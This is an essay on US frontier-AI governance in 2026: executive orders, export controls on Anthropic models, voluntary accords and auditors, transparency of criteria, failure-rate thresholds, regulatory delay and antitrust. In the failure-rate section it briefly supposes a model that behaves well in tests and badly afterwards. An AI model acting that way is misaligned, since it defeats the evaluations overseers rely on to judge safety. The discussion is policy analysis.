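Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so President Trump has relied on executive orders, existing export rules and voluntary agreements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reproduces and annotates his order of 2 June. The order invites companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". An earlier draft asked for 90 days.

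The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The researchers note that the order does not cover biological weapons or models that a company uses only internally. One of them warns that leaving out internal models could encourage companies to use more of their AI internally, where the public would know less about it.

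The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The public lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before launching it more widely.

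The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. The administration finished its framework for the June order in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

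The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September, is also voluntary. In December the companies agreed to deadlines for carrying it out, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

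Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments that have dates requires a company to hold back a model its auditor considers unsafe.

| Measure | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Power to stop a release | Role of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, subject to the Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Cannot offset a risk that fails the company's criteria |
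| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company | None, though the states can impose fines | Left to the company |
| June executive order | Not specified | None in the order itself | Not specified |
| Export controls on Anthropic | The Commerce Department | Used in June 2026 | No published test |
| White House Accord | The company, with an auditor it hires | None in the dated commitments | Not specified |

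### Decisions without published criteria

A government can have the right to block dangerous models but not to do so under secret rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June withdrawal arbitrary, but reports that Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

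De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a practical test. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out:

- what makes a model subject to review
- how long the review can last
- who gets early access and why
- how a company can appeal
- what the government will tell the public

In August 2026, the federal process failed on all five. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, but the government had not published how it chose them.

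Officials have some reason for secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass it. De Mooy replies that the United States could publish its thresholds for AI while keeping its assessment methods classified, as it has long done with its export rules, where the published thresholds include the length of encryption keys.

Trump won an election, which gives his officials a better claim than Anthropic's executives to decide what risks Americans should take. But voters cannot judge a decision if they never learn the reasons for it. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether the administration withdrew the models because they were dangerous or because it wanted to punish the company. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who control a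 release can demand other concessions in return. Rawls required officials to give reasons that other citizens could accept, which would rule out secret reasons. The withdrawal may have prevented serious harm but still lacked procedural legitimacy.

### The right to life

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments must regulate AI, based on the right to life in human rights treaties as well as the precautionary principle. Under those treaties, states must not only refrain from killing people but also protect them from threats that others create. They say this duty covers threats from AI companies, even when it is uncertain whether those threats are real.

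A January 2025 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights gives them some support. The court found that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to deal with decades of illegal toxic dumping near Naples. It did not require proof of what the pollution had done to each resident's health. But the Italian authorities knew about the dumping, and studies had linked it to disease. A government could reply that no comparable evidence exists for human extinction from AI.

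The duty would also be hard to enforce. The European court has no authority over the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. Patients waiting for new treatments have a right to life too, so a government might cite the same right to justify moving faster. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would have to decide whether a disclosure law like SB 53 was enough or whether the government had to set a limit on risk.

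### Choosing a failure rate before testing

Levy and Perl point out that no major AI law or framework puts a number on acceptable risk. In aviation, critical functions such as flight control must fail less than once in a billion hours. For AI, they propose that a competent authority publicly set an acceptable failure rate, and the conditions in which it applies, before anyone tests the system. Otherwise a company could look at its results and choose a limit it has already met.

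The authority's choice is a value judgment, so a legislature could make it after public debate and leave the testing to engineers. This would apply Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts.

Levy and Perl test a system by making many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and recording how confident the system is in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, the researchers can use the curve to estimate the chance of an error, even if no error appeared in the sample. In tests on small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took minutes instead of hours.

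The method suits the automatic braking system that Levy and Perl use as their example, where engineers can define a failure and vary the images at random. It does not measure deliberate attacks, and the scores do not always follow a bell curve. The method would fail completely if a model behaved well during tests and badly afterwards. Language models are also sensitive to trivial changes. In research that Levy and Perl cite, leading models switched between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time when the form of a harmful request changed slightly.

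A low failure rate can also be misleading when a system has many users. If a billion people each sent a model ten requests a day, a failure rate of one in a billion would still produce ten failures a day. To set a limit on catastrophic risk, the authority would need to know how many of those failures could kill large numbers of people, which nobody has measured.

### Delay and protection for large companies

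Strict drug approval can save lives, but it can also lead to deaths by delaying useful drugs. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few of them were American. Congress tightened the law in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman later found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more from the delays than they had gained from the extra protection. Some researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes, such as a shortage of new discoveries.

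Opponents of approval requirements for AI expect similar losses. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the federal restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. It quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". Companies have sometimes delayed or withheld models in the EU and the UK, according to research listed alongside GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). The EU's AI Act cannot explain all of these delays, since it does not apply in the UK.

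Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition. A review that costs $5 million is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in sales, but could ruin a start-up. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order could let the leading companies help write rules that keep new competitors out, because it has government agencies work with AI developers to design the framework and choose "trusted partners".

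California and New York reduce this problem by exempting companies with lower revenue from the main duties in their laws. But a start-up with almost no sales could train a very dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework. A threshold based on a model's abilities would cover the start-up, but regulators would then have to measure those abilities reliably.

### The antitrust lawsuit

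AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but US competition law makes this risky. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Competitors are also generally free to ask the government for regulation, even if it would restrict competition.

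A direct agreement between companies to delay new models would be much harder to defend. In 1978, engineers defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for restricting competition. If judges applied that reasoning to AI, companies could not defend a joint pause by showing that it prevented a catastrophe.

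Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.
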